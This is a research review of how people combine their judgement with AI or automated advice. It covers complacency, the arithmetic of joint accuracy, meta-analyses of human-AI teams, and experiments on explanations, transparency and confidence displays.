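Recruiters made by far the best decisions with the perfect AI. Those with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the other imperfect AI. They also made correct decisions one percentage point more often, but that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.52). The evidence that they did better was stronger, though still borderline (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the adjustments), on a confidence-weighted score, which rewards people for being sure when they are right and penalises them for being sure when they are wrong.

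The clearest result is that recruiters with the worse AI spent 50% longer on each application than those with no AI. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the times don't quite show that the better AI made people put in less effort than they would have alone. However, the recruiters with the worse AI did not open significantly more sections of each application, which was Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort.

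Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were right 74% of the time. They would have been right about 85% of the time if they had followed it blindly, so blind trust doesn't explain their poor results either. In the model, a recruiter never does worse than the AI alone, but in the experiment these recruiters did worse by 11 points.

The results suggest that the better AI's users caught fewer of its mistakes. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI rejected its advice on about 47 of every 100 applications and made the right decision on about 75. If following the AI means making the decision it recommended, they must have rejected nearly all of its 25 wrong recommendations and more than 20 right ones. The same arithmetic implies that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI caught only about half of its 15 mistakes but also rejected fewer right recommendations. These are rough inferences from adjusted averages,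 and a detection rate above 90% seems surprisingly high for people who were right on only 72% of applications without help.

Dell'Acqua attributes most of the benefit of the worse AI to experienced recruiters, who did better with it than inexperienced ones. But the estimates for the two groups are too uncertain to show that experience made the difference.

The claim that worse AI can produce better teams has spread more widely than this evidence justifies. In 2026, the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* called the results "clear and striking", but it still cited the 2022 working paper and mentioned no replication. If the true difference in correct decisions is one percentage point, a replication would need almost 20 times as many recruiters to have a good chance of detecting it.

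### Is checking less a fault?

The word "complacency" suggests that the operator has done something wrong. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection from 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argue that a missed signal does not by itself prove complacency. A researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked, then show that the operator checked less often.

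Suppose an operator is watching several instruments and should ideally look at one gauge every 20 seconds. A fault that shows for only ten seconds will go unseen about half the time, even if the operator follows that schedule exactly. The low detection rate would result from the design of the job. This is a serious objection to the flight-simulator experiments described earlier, which measured how many failures people caught without establishing how often they should have looked.

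One reply is that people in those experiments monitored much better when the automation's reliability kept changing, so better monitoring was possible. But it was worthwhile only if the extra attention didn't make their steering and fuel management too much worse.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation. It was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which seems to support the claim that they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain if they were growing complacent.

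The best amount of checking depends on how the effort of checking is weighed against the harm from missed mistakes. In Lijo's model it falls steadily as the AI improves, whereas in Bagheri and Jamieson's it does not change, so the same reduction in checking could be sensible under Lijo's model and negligent under the other. The best amount also depends on whose interests are counted, since a pharmacist paid by the prescription may check as much as is worthwhile for the pharmacist but far less than a patient would want.

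Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation avoids some of this dispute, because researchers can observe where people direct their attention without deciding whether anyone is to blame. But they still have to judge why people check less before changing anything, since the right response depends on the cause. If Priya rarely checks because she believes a 90% accurate AI is 99% accurate, she needs better information. That won't help if she already knows the true figure but bears little of the loss when the AI is wrong.

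## Does a more accurate AI make the person and the AI together more accurate?

A more accurate AI usually makes the person and the AI together more accurate, but their joint accuracy tends to rise by less than the AI's own. In the 2025 lie-detection experiment described earlier, people with the good model did far better than people with the poor one, but not as well as the good model alone. Sometimes a better AI helps people very little. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters did about as well with a 75% accurate AI as with an 85% accurate one.

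### What overriding the AI does to accuracy

When a question has only two possible answers, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one. This corrects the AI if it was wrong and introduces a mistake if it was right. So

joint accuracy = AI accuracy − share of cases where the person overrides a right answer + share where the person corrects a wrong one

Ruth, for example, answered 100 questions with an AI that was 80% accurate. She overrode ten of its right answers and corrected eight of its wrong ones, so their joint accuracy was 80 − 10 + 8 = 78%.

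An AI's accuracy and how often a person follows it determine the range of accuracy the two can reach together. Suppose an AI is right 66.7% of the time and a person follows it in 90% of cases. If the other 10% are all corrections, joint accuracy is 76.7%. If they are all new mistakes, it is 56.7%. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give this range as 43.3% to 77.7%. That must be an error, because changing one answer in ten cannot move accuracy by more than ten percentage points. They are right that the range is much wider, from 33.3% to 100%, for someone who follows this AI only 66.7% of the time.

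Overriding an AI's answers improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides correct a mistake, which becomes harder as the AI improves. Overriding a random 10% of answers lowers accuracy from 66.7% to 63.3% with a weaker AI, but from 95% to 86% with a stronger one. Someone who overrides 10% of the stronger AI's answers can't do better than the AI alone, even if they catch every mistake. Only 5% of its answers are wrong, so they would also replace at least as many right answers, leaving accuracy at 95% at best.

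### What an ideal combination could achieve

A person and an AI can sometimes do better by pooling their evidence than by choosing between their answers. Signal detection theory sets an upper limit on how much two judges could gain this way. Here, sensitivity (d′) is how well a judge can tell two kinds of cases apart, such as scans with and without a tumour, rather than how well a person can tell right advice from wrong.

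Suppose each judge forms an impression of how strong the evidence is, and the random errors in the two impressions are independent. The best team adds the impressions together after multiplying each by its judge's d′, so that the better judge counts for more. This gives

team d′ = √(human d′² + AI d′²)

The formula comes from dividing the distance between the averages for the two kinds of case by the spread of the random errors. With the weighting, the distance is human d′² + AI d′², and the spread is the square root of that sum.

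A judge with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time if the two kinds of case are equally common and the judge doesn't favour either answer. The table shows what a person with that sensitivity could add to three different AIs.

| AI's d′ | AI alone | Ideal team | Gain over the AI | Team that weights both judges equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 76.0% | 6.9 points | 76.0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 2.7 points | 85.6% |
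| 3 | 93.3% | 94.3% | 1.0 point | 92.1% |

As the AI becomes more accurate, so does the ideal team, but the person contributes less. Using the wrong weights also lowers the team's accuracy by more. Weighting the two judgments equally is best when the person and the AI are equally accurate, but with the most accurate AI in the table, it makes the team less accurate than the AI alone.

### Aids that only say yes or no

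Many decision aids don't show the evidence behind their output. An alarm, for example, only sounds or stays silent, so the user cannot tell a borderline case from an obvious one. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) worked out the most a person can gain from such an aid.

The person should require less evidence to answer yes when the aid's answer is yes, and more when it is no. The better the aid, the larger this shift should be, ranging from no shift for a useless aid to always following a perfect one.

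Even ideal users gain less from these aids than the previous formula suggests. When the person and the aid both have a d′ of 1, their best combined d′ is about 1.3 instead of 1.41. When the aid's d′ is 2, the best combined figure is about 2.06, hardly better than the aid alone. Meyer and Kuchar give an approximation for the best combined d′:

√(human d′² + aid d′² − 0.3 × human d′ × aid d′)

They point out that the true gains are probably even smaller, because the calculation assumes that the person and the aid have independent information. In practice, both often rely on much the same evidence and make some of the same mistakes.

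People can also give the aid too much or too little weight. The next table applies Meyer and Kuchar's method to a person who is right 69.1% of the time without help. It shows joint accuracy in three cases: when the person judges the aid's accuracy correctly, when they treat every aid as 75% accurate, and when they treat every aid as 90% accurate.

| Aid's true accuracy | Judged correctly | Treated as 75% accurate | Treated as 90% accurate |
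|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.5% | 67.6% | 61.5% |
| 69% | 74.2% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| 84% | 84.8% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| 93% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

Treating the weakest aid as 70% accurate is enough to cancel its small benefit, and trusting it more than that makes the person less accurate than they would be alone. A person who trusts it too little loses at most 1.4 points, because they still get 69.1% right if they ignore it. With the strongest aid, the danger is trusting it too little. Someone who treats it as 75% accurate does much better than they would alone, but 3.3 points worse than the aid does by itself.

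Misjudging how much to trust the aid matters least when the person and the aid are about equally accurate. In the second row, the two are more accurate together than either is alone, even if the person badly overestimates the aid.

In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people generally adjusted too little to how accurate an aid was. They relied too little on good aids and kept responding to warning lights that were unrelated to the state of the system. Bhattacharya and colleagues similarly found that people assumed good and bad advisers were about equally accurate. Relying too little on a good aid and trusting a bad one both reduce joint accuracy, but only trusting a bad one leaves people worse off than having no aid.

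### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early test of whether people and AI do better together. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

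People with an AI did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64). Hedges' g is a version of Cohen's d that corrects for small samples. But people with an AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The second result depends heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

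One study in the analysis shows both patterns, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, people corrected the AI's mistakes more often than they overrode its correct answers, by 17 cases in every 100, but with the hotel reviews they overrode correct answers more often, by four cases in every 100.

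Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. People may also be reluctant to switch to the AI's answer, which could be another part of the explanation. This reluctance does little harm when they are more accurate than the AI, but a lot when they are less accurate.

The hotel-review team was less accurate than its AI, but the people on it gained 14 points over working alone, compared with nine for the bird team. Across all the experiments, people also gained more from AIs that were better than they were (g = 0.74), so these results are not a reason to use a weaker AI. When an AI becomes more accurate than its user, the team usually keeps improving, but it then counts as a success only if it at least matches the AI.

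The results behind these averages differ greatly between experiments, most of which predate the widespread use of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the studies, extract their results and combine them. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

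The pattern was the same. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The gain over people working alone was again larger when the AI outperformed the person. The intervals for the two analyses overlap, so the larger shortfall here is not good evidence that teams have got worse.

The comparison with the better of the two is also the less reliable part of the new analysis. It uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies of generative AI never tested the AI alone. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. A second AI model audited the agents' work, but the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

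In the newer analysis, teams did better compared with the stronger partner alone when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation across studies, so those tasks may have suited teamwork for other reasons.

### Is an aid below 70% accuracy harmful?

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled studies of imperfect automation and concluded that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. People still often cite 70% as the minimum reliability for automated systems.

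The evidence for a precise threshold is weak. In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues called the 2007 analysis "informal" and did a more rigorous one for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The agency wanted to know whether a system that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough. Using 12 studies, the researchers estimated that automation starts to help at 65% reliability, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the true figure could be far below 70%.

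Rein and colleagues also found that a warning system's reliability depends on whether one counts the times it correctly gives no warning. Most pairs of aircraft never come into conflict, and the system is correct every time it gives no warning about one of them. The system's reliability was above the top of the researchers' interval when they counted a large set of these cases, and below the bottom when they counted none. The threshold is therefore not much use, because the same system can fall on either side of it depending on what is counted.

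There is also no reason to expect a single threshold for everyone. In the calculation above, a 60% accurate aid slightly helps a person who is right 69% of the time if they know its accuracy, but harms them if they think it is 75% accurate. A person who is right 99% of the time has very little to gain from a 75% accurate aid and could easily become less accurate by listening to it.

The shape-sorting experiments in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* test the threshold more directly, because one of the aids was only 50% accurate. On a question with two answers, that is no better than a coin toss, so the aid could only do harm. It slowed the students down, but they were not significantly less accurate with it than without it in either experiment.

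The better aid was 82% accurate, well above the supposed threshold, but it helped less than one might expect. In the second experiment, it made students more accurate on the difficult shapes but not on the easy ones. In the first experiment, even on the difficult shapes, it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point over working alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results show that a very inaccurate aid need not reduce people's accuracy much, at least when they can find out how bad it is. The students learned the correct answer after each of hundreds of decisions, and they could see the shape themselves. A useless aid would probably do more harm to people who received no feedback or found the task too hard to judge for themselves. The exclusions mentioned earlier may have hidden some harm in the first experiment, but nobody was excluded on those grounds in the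 second, and accuracy still did not fall significantly.

### Keeping the two judgements separate

If people are bad at deciding when to take an AI's advice, one solution is to have them judge cases without seeing it. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their shared answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

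The researchers simulated this procedure with judgements that people had already made without help, and compared its accuracy with that of people who received AI advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

This is because the second person sides with the AI more often than someone defending their own first answer does. When the AI disagreed with the first person and was right, the second person chose its answer 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received advice switched to it. But the tree also lets through more of the AI's mistakes. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

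When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice, so it is a poor choice where the AI's rare mistakes are much more harmful than its users' ordinary mistakes.

The tree also needs more labour. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas the advice method used only one person. Some of the tree's advantage may therefore come from having an extra person. People did slightly worse in the tree than with advice when the second person was a poor performer.

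Suppose two people and an AI decide by majority vote, each person is 80% accurate, and everyone's mistakes are independent. With an 85% accurate AI, the team is right 91.2% of the time, more often than any of its members. Raising the AI's accuracy by 10 points, to 95%, raises the team's by only 3.2 points, to 94.4%, so the AI would do slightly better alone.

In this simple model, the three together are more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of each person's odds. People who are 80% accurate have odds of 4 to 1, so they can improve on an AI with odds of up to 16 to 1, or about 94% accuracy. The limit is about 84% for people who are 70% accurate, and nearly 99% for people who are 90% accurate. Experts can therefore improve on even very accurate AIs, but only if their mistakes are independent of the AI's.

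### Showing people the AI's two best answers

Another approach is to give people alternatives to consider. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), with more than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The questions covered general and specialist knowledge, long texts and the detection of deception.

The AI was right on 68.9% of the main test questions, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer of several people working without it. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would raise accuracy only to about 78%. The best method the researchers found reached 69.3%, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

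The researchers then picked questions the AI was least confident about. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. On the 122 questions used for testing, their accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

Most of this gain came from people accepting right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a rise that was not statistically significant. With so few questions, a modest benefit from the second answer when the first was wrong could easily have gone undetected. But participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

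All the participants were ordinary online workers, and some of the questions would challenge a specialist. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might be able to correct more of the AI's mistakes.

### Equally accurate AIs that make different mistakes

How much a person can add depends on which mistakes the AI makes as well as how many. If Ruth had been wrong on every case that her 80% accurate AI got wrong, no way of choosing between their answers could have been more than 80% accurate. They were both wrong on only ten of the 100 cases, so the limit was 90%.

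People and AI make different mistakes on some tasks. In one of the deception tests used by Xu and colleagues, people were better at noticing social manipulation, and the AI was better at noticing technical threats. In another, people spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. It was hard to know in advance whose judgement to use.

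An AI's developers can sometimes choose which mistakes it makes. A system that screens for disease can flag every doubtful case, which produces false alarms, or only the clear ones, which misses some patients. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research compared such patterns of error. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) did so with 58 players of *Stall Catchers*, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or stalled.

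After some practice, the players judged 40 videos alone. They then practised with one of three simulated AIs and judged another 40 videos with its help. Half of the videos showed stalls, and each AI was right on 75% of the videos.

| AI | Stalled vessels it recognised | Flowing vessels it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% |
| Cautious about reporting stalls | 55% | 95% |
| Quick to report stalls | 95% | 55% |

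Without AI help, players recognised 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalled ones. The AI that readily reported stalls should therefore have suited them best, since it caught the stalls they tended to miss and its false alarms were about flowing vessels, which they were better at recognising. Players did accept fewer wrong recommendations from this AI (on 8% of all videos) than from the one that reported stalls less readily (13%).

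The benefit was clearest among players of middling skill, whose accuracy without an AI averaged 68%. Among the eight who used the AI that was quick to report stalls, accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, and six did better than the AI. With each of the other two AIs, accuracy rose by about four points, which was not statistically significant, and only seven of 25 players did better than the AI.

The weakest players improved from 51% to 67% whichever AI they used, but remained below the AI's own 75%. The strongest players stayed at 88%. The theory of ideal combinations would suggest this pattern, since partners of similar ability have the most to gain from combining their strengths.

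The evidence that the type of error made the difference is weak. Across all 58 players, the three AIs did not produce significantly different results. The statistical test that found a difference among the middling players averaged their accuracy with and without the AI, so the difference partly reflects the most successful group's slightly higher accuracy at the start. The result also comes from eight people and needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to design a medical system.

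If the effect is real, it does not seem to depend on people understanding it. After working with the AI, most players said they did not know what types of mistake it made. Sixteen players who had used the AI that was quick to report stalls answered a more specific question. Ten of them thought it made equal numbers of mistakes on stalled and flowing vessels, and only five correctly said that it made more on the flowing ones.

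## Does more information about an AI's choices help people work with it?

More information helps when it lets people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but much of what designers add to AI advice doesn't. People have done better when they could see the AI's confidence in each answer, provided that confidence was noticeably lower for wrong answers. Seeing the facts behind a recommendation also helps. Explanations often just lead people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and showing the AI's overall accuracy usually changes little.

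### What the information has to do

Suppose a border officer's computer reports that a traveller's face does not match the passport photo. It could show its reasons, such as the shape of the jaw, or its confidence, such as a 70% chance that the faces differ. It could show the facts it used, such as the photo's age, and the outcomes it projected from them, such as how much the face should have changed. Or it could show how often it has been right overall, such as in 93% of past cases.

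Reasons, confidence and facts differ from one traveller to the next, but the computer's track record is the same for all of them. The track record can therefore help the officer decide how often to follow the computer, but not which of its answers to doubt.

Information can make people agree with an AI more often without helping them judge its advice. Of the two invented participants, Tom got more answers right than Ruth only because he followed the AI more often. An explanation that made Ruth behave like Tom would raise her accuracy without showing her which of the AI's answers were wrong. If the AI were worse, the same explanation would lower her accuracy.

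*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier research on AIs that explain their answers. It lists eight studies of such AIs. In all eight, people using the AI did no better than the AI alone. Anything that made people agree with those AIs more would have tended to raise people's accuracy, even if it gave them no information.

### Showing the facts behind a recommendation

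Some of the most favourable evidence comes from Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. They had 193 people in Western Australia choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and hazards along the route, such as thunderstorms. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles, and was 65% reliable for half the participants and 90% reliable for the rest. Participants read only a rough description of the aid's reliability, but learned after each mission whether it had been right.

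All participants saw the aid's final scores for both vehicles, and half also saw a chart of the hazards the aid had considered and how much each had changed the scores. If the aid had overlooked a storm, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart, so people could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

| | Less detail | More detail | 65% reliable aid | 90% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
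| Right advice handled correctly | 88% | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 18.0 | 13.5 | 17.2 | 14.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | no clear difference | no clear difference | 2.30 | 3.14 |

The extra detail made people faster and more accurate but didn't make them trust the aid more. It mainly helped people with the less reliable aid. With less detail, they used its correct advice less well than people with the more reliable aid did, but with more detail this difference was no longer significant.

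To handle right advice correctly, participants had to accept it and also say whether the aid's information was accurate. The fuller display made the second part much easier, so some of the accuracy gain from 88% to 94% could come from better judgments of the information.

More detail did not help people reject wrong advice. With the 90% reliable aid, people rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations when they had more detail and 67% when they had less. With the 65% reliable aid, people who had more detail rejected a larger share of the wrong recommendations, 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with a reliable aid did not examine the extra information closely, though the study did not track where participants looked. The 90% reliable aid gave at most 12 wrong recommendations, so these rates are imprecise.

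Gegoff and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments that had varied both transparency and reliability. In one, by Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), people supervised a simulated swarm of vehicles. Transparency improved their use of the automation and raised their trust about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. The other, with a simulated team of soldiers, found only that people trusted a more reliable system more. Other vehicle-selection experiments, some by members of Gegoff's group, have mostly found that transparency can improve decisions without slowing people down. But in some studies, transparency made no difference or made people agree with the automation too readily.

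### Reasons can persuade without informing

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with an AI about as accurate as its users, so users could not improve much just by agreeing with it more often. Their 1,626 participants, all online workers, either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law-school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. Some participants saw its answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law-school questions.

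On all three tasks, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either the AI alone or people working alone. On the beer reviews, for example, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. People who also saw highlights were right 88% of the time. No type of explanation, even one written by a human expert, made people significantly more accurate on any task than showing the answer and confidence alone. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

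Users still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of users who saw the best-liked explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Users' opinions are therefore a poor measure of whether information helps them.

The explanations may have added so little partly because the confidence scores already indicated where most of the AI's mistakes were. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, and seven were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident.

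Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people arguments for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Knowing that the AI may be wrong is not enough if people can't work out the right answer, especially on a law-school question with four options.

The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, highlighting the text behind its answer made people about 5% more accurate than showing only its confidence. Most people got these reviews right without help, so the highlights may have let them see that the AI had misread the text. But the set included only eight of the AI's mistakes, so one or two unusual reviews could have produced this result.

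Wrong explanations can do a lot of harm to people who know little about the subject. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The students had not yet started their main clinical training. One group had no help, one read correct AI explanations, and one read plausible but misleading ones. The table gives the results as reported in *Study*, a news article about the trial by Solan (2026).

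| | No help | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Explanations made students more confident whether they were correct or not. Students given misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they couldn't use their confidence to tell when they were wrong.

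The trial is stronger evidence that misleading explanations do harm than that correct ones don't help. If 91% of answers in the misleading group were wrong and 70% of those matched the explanation, students chose the answer it supported about 64% of the time. Students given correct explanations chose the right answer only 23% of the time. Students who can't tell good explanations from bad should follow both about equally often, so the two sets must have differed in some other way. For example, the correct explanations may have pointed to an answer less clearly. Students without help also did barely better than guessing, so the questions were a hard test of any advice.

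No group in the trial saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the trial can't show how much of the harm came from the explanations. Each group also saw either all correct or all misleading explanations, so no student had to sort correct explanations from misleading ones.

Persuasive explanations can still help people on average if the AI is accurate enough. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation for AI skin diagnoses on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. If those are percentage points, the explanations help lay people on average when the AI is right more than about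 62% of the time, since 0.62 × 13 roughly equals 0.38 × 21. A more accurate AI would increase the average gain, even if people became no better at noticing its mistakes.

### When a clear model hides its mistakes

Designers can use a model simple enough for people to see how it works, instead of explaining individual answers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either eight features or just two, floor area and number of bathrooms. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some saw how much weight the model gave each feature.

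In the first experiment, the last two of the 12 apartments were unusual. One had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced these apartments far too high because it added the same amount for each bathroom, however small the apartment was. The researchers measured how far people's estimates differed from the model's.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments. People who saw either model's weights also corrected its large mistakes less than people who saw only its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected a clear model to make mistakes easier to spot. The result held up in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

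In the third experiment, people estimated each price themselves before seeing the model, and the clear model's mistakes were no longer harder to correct. The difficulty in the earlier experiments had two likely explanations. Participants had first guessed what the model would predict, which could have pulled their own estimates towards the model's. Or the weights may have given them so much to read that they overlooked the unusual apartment.

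The fourth experiment left out the guessing, but people with the clear model still corrected its mistakes less. The difference disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. This favours the second reason, that people were reading too much to notice what was odd.

The model's weights were the same for every apartment, so they looked no different when it made a mistake. In the vehicle experiment, the storm symbol was missing from the chart only when the aid had overlooked something. Both displays made the system more transparent, but only the chart pointed to particular errors. Someone looking at the weights still had to notice the cramped apartment and work out why it was a problem.

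### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Confidence scores can be accurate in two ways. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that the AI is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. But if an AI is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated and its scores don't help users find its mistakes. To help, the scores have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is a form of AUC, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

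*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) compared AI advice with and without a display of the AI's confidence. 135 online workers sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, first alone and then with advice from one of three classifiers. Some saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw all 16 categories in shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence. The table shows how the confidence display changed the odds that people switched from their first answer and the odds that their final answer was right.

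| Classifier | Odds of switching | Odds of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | up 56% | down 23% |
| About as accurate as people | up 41% | no clear effect |
| More accurate than people | down 30% | up 14% |

With the best classifier, people who saw its confidence scores followed it less and were right more often. They may have learned to keep their own answer when they were sure and its confidence was low. With the worst classifier, people who saw the scores changed their answers more often and did worse. Its scores were the worst calibrated of the three classifiers, so they may have misled people, but the experiment can't separate the effect of bad scores from that of low accuracy.

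The green shades also showed people the classifier's second and third choices, which could account for some of the effects. The statistical analysis seems to treat every answer as independent, although each group had only 20 to 24 people, so the effects are less certain than they look.

Li and Steyvers use a mathematical model to show that a less accurate AI can be more helpful if its confidence is more informative. A person who is right with probability c on every question follows the AI only when its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than they are. If θ is the AI's accuracy,

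joint accuracy = θ × [1 − Φ(r)] + c × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)]

r = [logit(c) − logit(θ)] / d − d/2

Here d is the distance between the AI's average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones, in standard deviations, after converting the scores to log-odds. Logit(p) is the log-odds of p, or ln(p / (1 − p)), and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. So Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that the person ignores because the confidence is too low, and Φ(r + d) is the same share for its wrong answers. The first part of the formula counts the right answers taken from the AI, and the second counts those the person gets right alone.

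Suppose Marta and her AI are each right 55% of the time, but the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 (a d of 3.29). Because they are equally accurate, the logits cancel and r is −1.64. She therefore ignores 5% of the AI's right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The table compares this AI with one that is right 66% of the time but has an AUC of only 0.76.

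| Out of 1,000 questions | AI 66% accurate, AUC 0.76 | AI 55% accurate, AUC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Marta follows the AI | 714 | 545 |
| Right answers among these | 549 | 523 |
| Marta answers alone | 286 | 455 |
| Right answers among these | 157 | 250 |
| Total right | 706 | 773 |

The less accurate AI gives Marta slightly fewer right answers, but it shows her much more clearly when to rely on herself. An AI with useless confidence scores would have to be 77% accurate to help her as much.

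Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched coloured dots move across a screen and said which of four colours was most common. Participants were right 55% of the time on average before they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The table shows their accuracy afterwards, next to what the formula gives for Marta.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | Formula | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
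| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

People with the 55% accurate AI did significantly better than those with any of the first three. They sometimes beat the formula, which assumes that a person is equally sure of every answer, because people can also consider how sure they feel about each one.

The experiment's design favoured the less accurate AI. Its confidence was almost never misleading, and participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 rounds, so they could learn what its confidence scores meant. In real systems, more accurate AIs also tend to have more informative confidence. The correlation between the two was 0.84 among the language models that Li and Steyvers examined on a reading test.

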